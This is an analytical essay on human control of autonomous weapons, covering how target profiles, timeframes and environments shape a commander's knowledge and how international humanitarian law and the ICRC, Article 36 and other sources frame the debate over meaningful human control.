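# Human control of autonomous weapons and the information it needs: when, where and against what a weapon acts

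## What the user of an autonomous weapon decides and what is left open

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Some, such as landmines, are very simple, while others use radar or cameras to search a wide area before they strike. Better sensors and software have allowed these weapons to pick out more kinds of objects and armed forces to use them in more places. States have been arguing for more than a decade about whether the weapons need their own rules. Musco Eklund (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, traces the talks to informal meetings that began in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. Since 2017, state delegations have met under the convention as a Group of Governmental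 Experts.

Hardly any government in those talks disputes that people must keep some control over the use of force. Governments disagree about what that control consists of, and much of the disagreement is about what a commander needs to know. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon is responsible for the strikes that follow, but often does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. The commander can know other things, such as how long the weapon will stay active, who is in the area and what kind of object will trigger it. The governments dispute whether that is enough and how accurate such knowledge can be in a war.

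No definition of an autonomous weapon binds all states, but the main ones share a core. In 2012 the US Department of Defense defined it as a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Musco Eklund describes this wording as frequently used. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, also specifies how the weapon comes to use force. Under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), information from sensors triggers the force after activation, on the basis of a generalised description of a target. The sensors may measure heat, shape, weight, sound or radar reflections, and the technology can be simple and need not involve artificial intelligence. The definition excludes aircraft that only navigate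 by themselves, missiles that lock on to a target a person has picked out, and software that only helps people decide.

The newest official description of a lethal autonomous weapon system is in a report that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The looser phrase could cover a network in which one sensor finds a candidate target, another node confirms it and a third fires, with the roles changing with circumstances. A user of such a network might not know in advance which sensor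 would supply the data for a strike.

One of those drafts, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems), clarifies that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The user of an autonomous weapon may therefore decide a great deal, but does not choose the individual target.

### From planning to strike

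In a hypothetical case, intelligence reports say that a company of enemy tanks will come down a valley road in the afternoon, and a commander wants to stop them. The commander has a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area and dives on a target when its sensors find one.

During planning, the commander decides the purpose of the attack and chooses the weapon, which also determines the size of the explosion. The staff draw a search area on the map, set a period of two hours and choose a target type from those the weapon's software offers. They also gather what they can about the valley's villages, traffic and weather, and about the enemy's jamming equipment. Nobody yet knows exactly when or where the weapon will strike, what it will hit, or whether it will strike at all, but the commander can still change any of the settings or choose another weapon.

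Most of the legal argument depends on the next step, activation, which the ICRC defines as the point from which the system no longer needs human intervention to select and engage targets. Activation need not coincide with launch. An operator might fly the munition to the valley by remote control and only then switch it to autonomous mode, and a gun on a ship can go into automatic mode without leaving the deck. By activating the weapon, the commander fixes the area, the period, the type of target and the warhead, but leaves open which tank the weapon will hit, where on the road and at what minute it will strike, and who will be standing nearby.

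The weapon then searches without needing anyone to act, though a supervisor with a working radio link may watch and may be able to call it off. Meanwhile, vehicles and people continue to enter and leave the valley.

At some point the sensors return data that fit the description of the target. *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, calls what happens here the "sensor-analysis-force process". Sensors produce data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and force follows if the analysis meets certain conditions. No person evaluates the sensor data. The commander has set the conditions, but what meets them depends on what is in the valley.

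The sensor data determine the exact time and place of the strike. The commander lacked these details at activation because they did not yet exist, and the warhead detonates next to whatever is beside the target when the strike occurs.

A guided bomb aimed at a chosen building leaves much less open than an autonomous weapon does. Its user has picked the building, can study who works in it and what stands next door, and can choose the hour. The intelligence may still be faulty, someone may walk in while the bomb is falling, or the guidance may fail. The ICRC notes that a commander has to know whether GPS or a laser steers the bomb in order to judge how false GPS signals or a smoke screen would affect it. But all these doubts concern one place at one moment. Article 36 describes the difference as one between applying force to a "where and when" and applying force to a "what". A person using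 guns, artillery shells or aircraft bombs translates the target into a location and a time. With an autonomous weapon, the person specifies a kind of thing, and the location and time depend on what the sensors detect. The ICRC says that users of such weapons "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger a strike.

Commanders use autonomous weapons partly because they don't know exactly where a target will be at a given time. If they knew, they could use artillery. Article 36 lists several military advantages of these weapons, including the ability to hit objects whose precise location the commander does not know and to hit whatever enters an area later.

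### Target profiles

The *target profile* is the set of conditions under which the weapon applies force. Engineers may build it into a spring or write it into software. Many landmines respond to weight, some anti-armour munitions to the shape of a heat source, some torpedoes to sound, and some anti-missile systems to a radar signature.

A profile is distinct from the target it is meant to represent, most clearly in mines. In Article 36's example, an anti-personnel mine goes off when more than 10 kg presses on it. Treaties define such a mine as one designed to explode when a person approaches or touches it, but the spring responds only to weight, so a child or a goat can set it off as well as an enemy soldier. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kg has a narrower profile because fewer things press that hard, but a school bus will still set it off, as a tank would.

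Designers can reduce the gap between the profile and the intended targets, but a very narrow profile may fail to respond to a real target whose signal differs slightly from the expected one. A crude profile responds to more of the intended targets and more of everything else, so its user depends on tighter control over where the weapon operates. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general, used by a commander who means to hit armoured vehicles. The civilian harm could be large where civilian and military vehicles share the area, but the same profile might be adequate in an area that held only enemy armour. The user therefore has to know everything that falls within the profile, including things the user does not intend to hit.

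Future target profiles could take account of earlier sensor data or the surrounding scene, and a system might even construct its own. Germany proposed a definition that would limit the debate to roughly this last kind of system, which works out how to proceed without a set of pre-defined goals. This would exclude mines and missile defences, which would be a loss because most of the practical experience with unsupervised sensors and explosives comes from them.

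### Weapons that already work this way

Besides mines, the ICRC lists four groups of weapons in service that are autonomous or have an autonomous mode. Sensor-fused munitions scan the ground beneath them for armoured vehicles. Close-in weapon systems are fast-firing guns, usually on ships, that shoot down incoming missiles. Active protection systems defend tanks by destroying rockets just before they hit. The fourth group is certain loitering munitions, but many others are excluded because they strike only what an operator has picked on a screen.

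Armed forces mostly use these weapons under narrow conditions. The targets are military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Civilians are usually absent, or barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one place, and in almost all cases a human operator supervises in real time and can intervene. The officer in charge of a ship's missile defence can be fairly sure what it will fire at, because the threat is small, very fast and heading for the ship, and few civilian objects look like that on radar. Even so, Article 36 mentions "problematic incidents" with weapons of this kind.

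Armies have laid mines on land with far fewer limits than they now place on other autonomous weapons, although states restricted automatic contact mines at sea as early as 1907. The ICRC calls the humanitarian consequences unacceptable, and in 1997 a large majority of states banned anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them.

The orderly practice with ship defences depends on the narrow conditions of their use, so it is not evidence about autonomous weapons in general. Those conditions are loosening. The ICRC sees military interest moving towards swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a broader range of targets and situations.

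### Timeframe, environment and objectives

If the user cannot know the particular target, more general information has to stand in for that knowledge. It comes in three kinds.

*Timeframe* is the period between activation and the last possible strike, and when within that period strikes may occur. *Environment* is the area in which the weapon operates, including the people, objects, weather, terrain and enemy countermeasures there. *Objectives* covers both what the commander wants to attack and to avoid, and what the weapon's settings will in fact lead it to attack. Article 36 drew a similar division in its 2016 background paper *Key elements of meaningful human control*, which calls for accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.

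An error in each kind of information produces a different wrong strike. In the valley example, the timeframe could be wrong. The commander believes the munition will shut down after two hours, but someone has left it set to four. In the third hour the tank crews surrender, and the commander's own soldiers begin to drive the captured tanks away. The munition finds a tank of the right type in the right valley and kills the soldiers inside.

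Even when the timing is right, the commander's staff can be wrong about the environment. Suppose they believe that the village by the road is empty because it was empty on Monday, but several families have since come home. The munition hits an enemy tank, as the commander intended, but the tank has stopped beside a house and the blast kills the people inside.

The commander may instead be wrong about the weapon's objectives. The commander knows when the weapon will stop and that farmers are in the fields with tracked harvesters, but believes that the target profile excludes farm machinery. The profile actually covers any large, hot engine on tracks, so the munition destroys a harvester and kills its driver, even though the commander had every fact about the valley right.

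Real errors will rarely involve only one of the three kinds of information, because each depends on the others. A crude target profile does little harm where only tanks can match it. An old report about the village matters less if the weapon is active for two minutes than for two days. Article 36 argues that, for environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period always mean less predictability and therefore less control, though a wide stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

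### The rules that the user must apply

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places its duties on people. A machine can carry out technical steps, but a human commander must judge whether an attack is lawful and answer for that judgement. Three rules matter most here, and the account below follows the ICRC's.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered or been put out of action by wounds are also protected. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. In case of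 doubt, the law presumes that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian.

For autonomous weapons, a great deal depends on which of those four words applies. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, and that seldom changes between activation and strike. A civilian truck requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective by use, and only while that use lasts. Objectives by nature also tend to be easier for a sensor to distinguish from civilian objects. A weapon that responds to the sound, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to go off at a merchant ship, but a weapon meant for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A user who activated a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it would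 be carrying out an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids.

*Proportionality* prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The attacker judges this in advance, from what is reasonably foreseeable, and counts indirect harm as well as harm from the immediate blast. In the valley, the judgement might differ between a tank on an empty road and the same tank beside an inhabited house.

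*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as possible, and warn of attacks that may affect civilians when circumstances permit. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or interrupt an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. The duty to cancel continues after the attack has begun, so a commander cannot simply stop collecting information once the weapon is activated.

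### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its 2016 paper starts from two premises. The first is that most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, with no real awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Control therefore has to pass some threshold, which Article 36 calls "meaningful". It accepted that this word leaves open what the threshold is, as "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would have done, and offered the phrase as a way to structure the debate.

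The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. In 2020 Musco Eklund reported wide agreement that the concept was useful, but disagreement on basic matters, such as whether an operator must always be able to call off an attack. Musco Eklund concluded that the concept was still too poorly defined to be the basis of any regulation. The ICRC still uses the phrase. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, it urges states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

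The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which by September 2026 had become "control and human judgement". According to United Nations transcripts, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, and Türkiye said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not call for constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The choice of adjective is a small part of the disagreement. When the chair presented the finished report to states that month, Russia wanted to leave the forms and methods of control to each state, while Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control and warned against a patchwork of national interpretations, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties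 to the Convention*. In November the review conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Four views of who must know what underlie the rival terms. The ICRC holds that users must be able to foresee, before they activate a weapon, the effects of every strike it might carry out. Others reply that one person has never held all military knowledge, and that control is real if the chain of command as a whole has the information. A more optimistic view is that a weapon's sensors may supply better information at the moment of the strike than any user had at activation, so the user's ignorance need not count against the weapon. The most pessimistic view is that in a real war nobody, at any level, can know enough about what an autonomous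 weapon will do.

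## The view that users must be able to foresee every strike before activation

The ICRC holds that the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge, before activating it, whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful. Its October 2025 position paper makes the legal case, but much of the reasoning comes from two short papers for a UN meeting in April 2016: the background paper by Article 36 and its companion, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), by Roff and Moyes. Roff and Moyes describe a technology as a tool for turning a user's intent into an outcome in a particular context. On this account, a user who misunderstands the intent, the tool or the context does not control the outcome, even if it happens to be the one the user wanted.

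### What control consists of

Article 36 divides human control over a weapon into four elements:

1. *Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.* The weapon responds in expected ways, seldom fails, does no unwanted harm when it does fail, and works in a way that ordinary users can understand.
2. *Accurate information for the user.* The user knows what the attack is meant to achieve, how the weapon works and what surroundings it will operate in.
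3. *Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention.* Someone activates the weapon while the information is still relevant, and someone may need to be able to stop a weapon that operates for a long time.
4. *Accountability to a certain standard.* This covers the commander, and also the people who produce and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

Information on the *outcome sought* includes what the commander wants to avoid as well as what to hit. Without it, nobody can judge whether a particular target is worth attacking or whether an attack went wrong. Information on the *technology* covers the target profile and how the weapon applies force. A heavy explosive spreads blast and fragments over a wide radius, while an explosively formed projectile, a slug of metal that pierces armour, affects a much smaller area. In the valley, a commander might accept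 the projectile against a tank beside a house but reject the heavy explosive. Information on the *context of use* covers the weapon's surroundings, above all the presence of civilians and civilian objects.

The three kinds of information have to be combined because predictability is only partly a property of the weapon. Article 36 argues that it depends mainly on how the weapon interacts with a specific environment. A munition may reliably dive on every large, hot engine, but its user can predict very little about what it will strike in a valley whose traffic nobody has observed. The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini make a similar point about software in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They argue that knowing a system's programmed rules is not enough to predict what it will do, particularly in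 a city at war, because the environment also shapes its behaviour.

This is the basis for the claim that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period mean less control. A larger search area drawn around a small one contains everything in the small area that could trigger the weapon, plus other possible triggers. Article 36 argues that a longer period also reduces control because people and objects enter and leave in ways that nobody could anticipate, and because the commander's intent may change after activation. For example, an army that wanted a column of tanks destroyed at noon may have accepted its surrender by two o'clock.

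The claim is sound, but it only lets us compare uses that are otherwise alike. A commander cannot use it to judge whether ten minutes over a market town is better or worse than a day over open sea, or to find the point at which control is lost. How fast information goes out of date is a separate question, and can partly be measured. Still, some existing weapons can operate for long periods. The Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition, can search an assigned area for enemy radars for up to nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini single it out because it combines this long period with a limited ability to tell objects apart, in places where civilians may suddenly appear.

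### How much one attack can include

Many of the rules on the conduct of hostilities apply to each "attack". Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of them, defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, whether offensive or defensive. How much a single attack can include therefore determines how often a person has to check the target and weigh the harm to civilians.

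Article 36 accepts that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, but insists that an attack must have some boundary in space, time or concept. Armed forces distinguish the tactical level of a local fight from the operational level of a campaign and the strategic level of the war as a whole. If people made legal judgements only at the strategic level, they might judge a large operation lawful because of its broad expected results, even though many actions within it broke the law.

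The fear is that a commander might activate an autonomous weapon against all the tanks in a province for a week and call that one attack. The commander would then make one legal judgement while knowing very little about any of the places where the weapon might strike. Roff and Moyes call this a dilution of the information on which commanders base their judgements. They would require human judgement on each attack at the tactical level. A general's order at the operational or strategic level would not suffice, and a weapon could not go on from one attack to the next without a human order.

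Article 36 adds that states cannot rely on national weapon reviews to deal with the problem. Reviewers test whether a new weapon can comply with the law, but that test depends on the meaning of "attack", which the weapon itself may loosen.

Both papers admit that this reasoning has a gap. The law does not specify how close together the targets of one attack have to be, or how long one attack may last, so a commander cannot tell from "human control over individual attacks" alone when a new judgement is due. Roff and Moyes treat this vagueness as a reason for states to adopt an explicit requirement of human control, since a bare promise to comply with the law would leave them free to stretch what counts as one attack.

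The ICRC proposes a narrower definition, under which an attack is each instance of a weapon selecting and engaging a specific person or object, with one strike or several at once. The attack begins when a human activates the weapon. The ICRC acknowledges that legal opinion is divided. On other readings, everything the weapon does after activation is a single attack, or an attack begins only when something triggers the sensors. To support its reading, the ICRC cites the 1996 protocol on landmines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine. The precedent is helpful but not decisive, since a critic could argue that states had to write this into a treaty because the general law did not already provide it.

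Suppose the munition in the valley could hit three tanks. Article 36 might count this as one attack on one group of vehicles, provided the group stayed in a bounded area that the commander knew. The ICRC would count three attacks, all starting at activation. Counting each strike separately prevents a commander from hiding one unlawful strike in a largely lawful operation. But it also allows one activation to start several attacks with no new human decision between them, if the user has judged each one in advance. The user therefore needs to know a lot about each attack at activation.

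### The argument in steps

The ICRC's argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. International humanitarian law places its duties on people. A human has to decide whether an attack is lawful, and the decision has to fit the circumstances of that attack.
2. Every strike by an autonomous weapon is an act of violence against the enemy, so every strike has to comply with the rules on attacks.
3. After activation, the weapon needs no human decision in order to strike. The user therefore has to make the legal judgement before activation.
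4. At that point the user does not know what will trigger a strike, exactly when and where it will happen, or who will be nearby.
5. The user therefore has to judge all the possible strikes, whatever may trigger them, over the whole area and the whole period, and to allow for changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable.
6. A person can do this only if the number of possible outcomes is small.
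7. The use of the weapon therefore has to be subject to strict limits, including limits on its targets, its area and its time.

When the ICRC reissued the paper in March 2026, it added a summary that restates this reasoning and the limits that follow from it.

Most governments accept something like the first step. In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts affirmed that human judgement is essential for the use of these weapons to comply with the law. A lawyer could still object that the rules require a certain analysis but don't specify who or what must perform it.

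The ICRC's wording of the third step, that people can make the legal assessments only before activation, is too strong. In the same paper, the ICRC asks for weapons that users can monitor and switch off, and a supervisor who switches off a weapon because a bus has appeared has made a judgement after activation. A weaker version of the argument holds. An autonomous weapon strikes unless somebody stops it, and a broken radio link or a very fast engagement may make stopping it impossible. A user who cannot count on a later chance to judge has to make the legal assessments before activation.

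### What the user must foresee under each rule

Under the rule of *distinction*, whatever triggers the weapon must be a lawful target at the moment of the strike. The ICRC concludes that users should activate these weapons only against targets whose legal status will probably stay the same until the strike. Objects that are military by nature usually meet this condition, but other targets may not. A hotel that houses troops becomes civilian again when they leave, and no sensor can detect whether enemy forces intend to cross a bridge.

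An object that is military by nature can change status. *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), a report by an International Law Association study group, gives the example of a deserted barracks that now houses refugees. The group's members disagreed about whether destroying an object that is military by nature always brings the definite military advantage that the law requires. They rejected sweeping or anticipatory classification of targets because attackers have to keep checking a target's status. This supports the ICRC's caution, but it also creates a difficulty, because activating a weapon against "tanks" is itself a classification in advance. The ICRC makes an exception, "to some extent", for objects that are military by nature. That seems reasonable for a short activation but much less so for a long one.

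The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which a user could be sure enough in advance about strikes on people. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound can go from lawful target to protected person in seconds. States disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium read it as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a base remains protected if the motive is private gain, but loses protection during the theft if it is meant to help the enemy. Nobody can settle such matters in advance for people who have not yet appeared. The ICRC therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

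Distinction also requires the user to understand the weapon. A user who activates it without knowing what, if anything, besides enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike is carrying out an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC compares this to "blind firing". On this reading, the user has broken the law even if the weapon happens to hit a tank.

*Proportionality* also requires the user to compare the civilian harm from each possible strike with its military advantage, both of which depend on time and place. The harm includes deaths and damage near the point of impact and foreseeable indirect effects, such as the loss of power to a hospital. Suppose that a tank is equally likely to be on any of twenty stretches of the valley road when the munition dives, and that a strike on one stretch would kill six civilians in a nearby house, while a strike on any other would kill none. On average, a strike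 would kill 0.3 civilians. A commander might well accept that average for a tank, but might find six deaths excessive.

The ICRC holds that every possible strike must be proportionate, not just the average. A critic could reply that the law prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and that before activation the average is the expected harm. This argument has some logical force but is of little practical use to a commander who knows about the house, because the commander can usually leave that stretch of road out of the search area. The duty to take feasible precautions also supports doing so. The argument matters more when the staff know that there are some inhabited houses but not where they are.

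Users may sometimes count the military advantage of several strikes together. Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that attackers should assess military advantage for the attack "as a whole". Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, gives the example of an army that destroys all the bridges over a river to halt an enemy advance, where destroying only one would achieve little. The ICRC allows similar reasoning when loitering weapons hit several radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system. Strikes without such a connection must each be justified by their own advantage, and connected strikes must together form a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise, counting their advantage together would allow the stretching that Article 36 fears.

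The duty to take all feasible precautions applies to the choice of weapon before it applies to the weapon's settings. According to the ICRC, a self-deactivation mechanism or a sophisticated fuse does not by itself fulfil this duty. If another available weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, or would leave time to warn civilians, the law may require the commander to use that weapon.

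In two cases from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, people used late information to stop or redirect an attack. On 14 April, after aircraft had carried out several attacks on a convoy, NATO planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces rarely moved in such large columns. As Quéguiner recounts, they suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off all attacks when it found civilian vehicles among the military ones. In the other case, a pilot who had already released a guided weapon at a radar noticed a church close by and steered the weapon into a wood. Both corrections depended on people noticing something unexpected and being able to act on it. The user of an unsupervised weapon would have had to consider the possibility of refugees in the convoy and a church near the radar before activation.

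### Why this leads to limits

Each of the ICRC's proposed limits removes some of the possible strikes a user would have to assess. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature reduces the risk that a target's legal status will change. Limits on area and duration reduce the number of places and changes to consider, and a cap on the number of engagements limits the harm from one mistaken activation. Supervision, with a means of switching the weapon off, lets a person reconsider after activation. Where supervision is not feasible, the weapon should have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself. Whether such limits would work, and how states might write them into a treaty, are separate questions.

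The ICRC would go beyond the existing rules by confining autonomous weapons to situations in which no civilians or civilian objects are present. Proportionality has never required this of other weapons, since a commander may lawfully attack a tank near a house if the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The ICRC argues that the user of an autonomous weapon often cannot make that comparison without knowing when and where a strike will happen. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the comparison is impossible in every case. If the warhead is small, the activation lasts ten minutes and the only farmhouse is at a known position, the commander may face a fairly ordinary judgement. The proposed limit would still rule out using the munition in the valley while farmers were working there.

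### How much information the law requires

Commanders must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. The ICRC adds that they must do everything feasible to obtain information that lets them meaningfully assess the attack's foreseeable consequences. This information must be up to date, and commanders must keep collecting and analysing it until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

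Quéguiner describes this as a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. An army must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it, but it need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. If time passes between the decision and the attack, it must update what it knows. If there is doubt about the target, it must get more information before attacking, and bombing on mere suspicion violates the rule of distinction.

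In the case of Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The International Law Association stresses that this is an objective standard. It allows for honest mistakes, but a commander who ignored available reports cannot use ignorance as a defence.

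A post on the ICRC's blog (2019), which gives its author's personal view, argues that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians has no time limit, so long before an attack armed forces must collect information about places where they are likely to fight. It says old census figures and city maps are not enough if forces can get something better. The post cites an Australian manual that calls for the best possible intelligence on concentrations of civilians, built-up areas and protected objects. Such intelligence is hard to get, the post explains. Stephen Townsend, the American general who commanded the coalition force in Iraq, said of his experience of urban combat that the city was changing faster than his forces could update their imagery.

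Feasibility depends on a commander's rank and resources. A senior commander may be able to send a surveillance aircraft when a lieutenant cannot, so the duty to obtain information can extend up the chain of command, according to the ICRC post. The International Law Association lists time, terrain, weather, troops and enemy activity among the relevant factors.

A commander who cannot feasibly find out whether the village is inhabited has not broken the duty to search, but may still have to refrain from launching the munition. "Feasible" qualifies the duty to search and to take precautions, while the prohibitions on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks contain no such qualification. The International Law Association quotes the chair of a session at an expert meeting who drew the same contrast between absolute prohibitions and relative precautions. The ICRC post likewise accepts that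 the law may sometimes require a commander not to attack without more information. This reading makes the case for foresight much stronger than one that lets a commander go ahead after taking every feasible step to get the information.

The required certainty is not a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, criticise the habit of treating it as a particular threshold, and argue that this does not reflect how armed forces choose targets. How the commander evaluates the information also matters, as well as how much there is. According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the evidence, including the quality of the sources, the remaining uncertainties and possible alternative explanations. For example, a report that a village is empty is more useful if the commander knows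 who checked, when, and what they could have missed.

There is some evidence that people judge strikes less well when they learn the details of a target late. Quéguiner draws on a Human Rights Watch study of the 2003 war in Iraq, which reported that the American procedure for estimating civilian harm usually worked rather well for targets planned in advance. It reported that the procedure worked much worse for "emerging targets", which appeared suddenly and had to be struck fast, and that these attacks were often disproportionate. An autonomous weapon's target resembles an emerging one because nobody can study its surroundings at the time of the strike. The comparison is imperfect, since the planners in Iraq were short of time, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may have days to prepare but has to study the whole area.

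### The objection that war never offers full knowledge

Many soldiers would call the demand to foresee every strike unrealistic. Commanders always act on partial and outdated reports, and if they had to foresee everything, they could not lawfully fire a howitzer. A commander who orders a tank platoon into a valley to destroy enemy armour does not foresee each shot either.

The comparison with the platoon leaves out the crews, who have legal duties of their own. Quéguiner considers a tank driver about to fire at a bridge who notices fleeing civilians sheltering beneath it. The driver may not assume that the planners took them into account, and has to suspend the attack at least long enough to let them leave or to have the order confirmed. The platoon's commander can leave details open because the crews will be there to deal with them. An autonomous weapon has no such crew, so its user has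 to deal with those details in advance or keep someone watching who can intervene.

The howitzer is a harder case, because no one is aboard the shell. Article 36 concedes that complete predictability may be out of reach, that armed forces already accept some uncertainty about the effects of their weapons, and that information about the context may be limited. But it argues that the ability to understand the context depends directly on the size of the area and the length of the operation. The user chooses both. A commander who activates the munition for two hours when twenty minutes would do adds to the unavoidable uncertainty of war. The howitzer gunner, by contrast, has a location and a time to investigate, and the shell lands within minutes at most.

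Under the ICRC's test, the user must allow for changes that are *reasonably foreseeable* and predict the weapon's effects with a *reasonable degree of certainty*. This is less strict than the phrase "every strike" suggests. The user must consider every kind of strike that a reasonable person would foresee, but is not legally at fault for one that nobody could have expected. A user who knows so little about the area that almost nothing is foreseeable cannot rely on this limit, because they have no basis for a judgement and must first obtain information.

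The objection exposes a real weakness in the view, which has no agreed measure of sufficient information. Article 36 openly acknowledges this, using the example of a weapon that attacks the individual vehicles of an armoured group. If the group is in a reasonably bounded area that the commander knows about, one judgement may cover all the vehicles. As the group spreads out, the commander understands less of the area, and at some point a single judgement is no longer reasonable. The law alone does not identify that point, so two careful officers could accept the whole argument and still disagree about whether to activate the munition in the valley.

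For this reason some supporters of human control would vary the requirement from weapon to weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), argue that meaningful human control has little content until someone specifies it, and object to a single form of control for all weapons. By default, they would have a human choose each target. States could agree on exceptions, such as a human veto over defences against incoming rockets, while a weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm would count in favour of stricter control. Their objection applies to proposals that prescribe the same procedure for every weapon. It is much weaker against the ICRC's test, which a ship's missile defence can pass fairly easily but a nine-hour search over farmland probably cannot.

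The argument also does not specify who must have the information. The rules refer to "those who plan or decide upon" an attack, in the plural, and Article 36 accepts that the information may come from a wide system of people and machines. It requires only that an understanding of the outcome, the technology and the context be brought together at some point where someone can make an informed judgement.

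## The view that the whole chain of command can hold the information

People who release weapons rarely know everything that makes the attack lawful. An analyst identifies the target, engineers test the weapon, a lawyer reads the file and a commander approves the attack. Supporters of a more flexible standard of control argue that, since armed forces already divide this knowledge among many people, it makes little sense to require the user of an autonomous weapon to hold all of it.

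### A standard drawn from existing weapons

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, tries to define control by examining how people control existing weapons. It responds to a much stricter 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. The committee wanted a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and to be able to react to any change since the planning stage and quickly suspend the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. If control in this sense has hardly ever existed in war, they argue, the definition cannot show what is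 new about autonomy.

The examples given for this view come from ordinary military operations. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows about it only from sensors and computers, may have seconds to decide, and leaves a computer on the missile to steer it. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement and a local commander has authorised the mission, but each soldier has a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. When an aircraft supports troops, the main decision to strike may rest with a controller on the ground. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or planes without a person approving each shot. People control these systems by setting the rules for their use, switching them on, and watching in case they have to switch them off.

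Horowitz and Scharre conclude that meaningful human control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their own action is lawful.
3. The design and testing of the weapon, and the training of its operators, make effective control possible.

The first component excludes a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The paper accepts "fire and forget" missiles because of the third component. The operator cannot recall one, but a trained operator understands how it will behave and where it is likely to fail.

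The second component covers the same subjects as Article 36's list but sets a lower standard for each person. Operators need "adequate" information, a word Horowitz and Scharre take from an earlier Article 36 paper, and no single operator needs complete information. Each may rely on other people's decisions, though not with "blind trust". If one person chooses the target and another releases the weapon, each is accountable for their own part.

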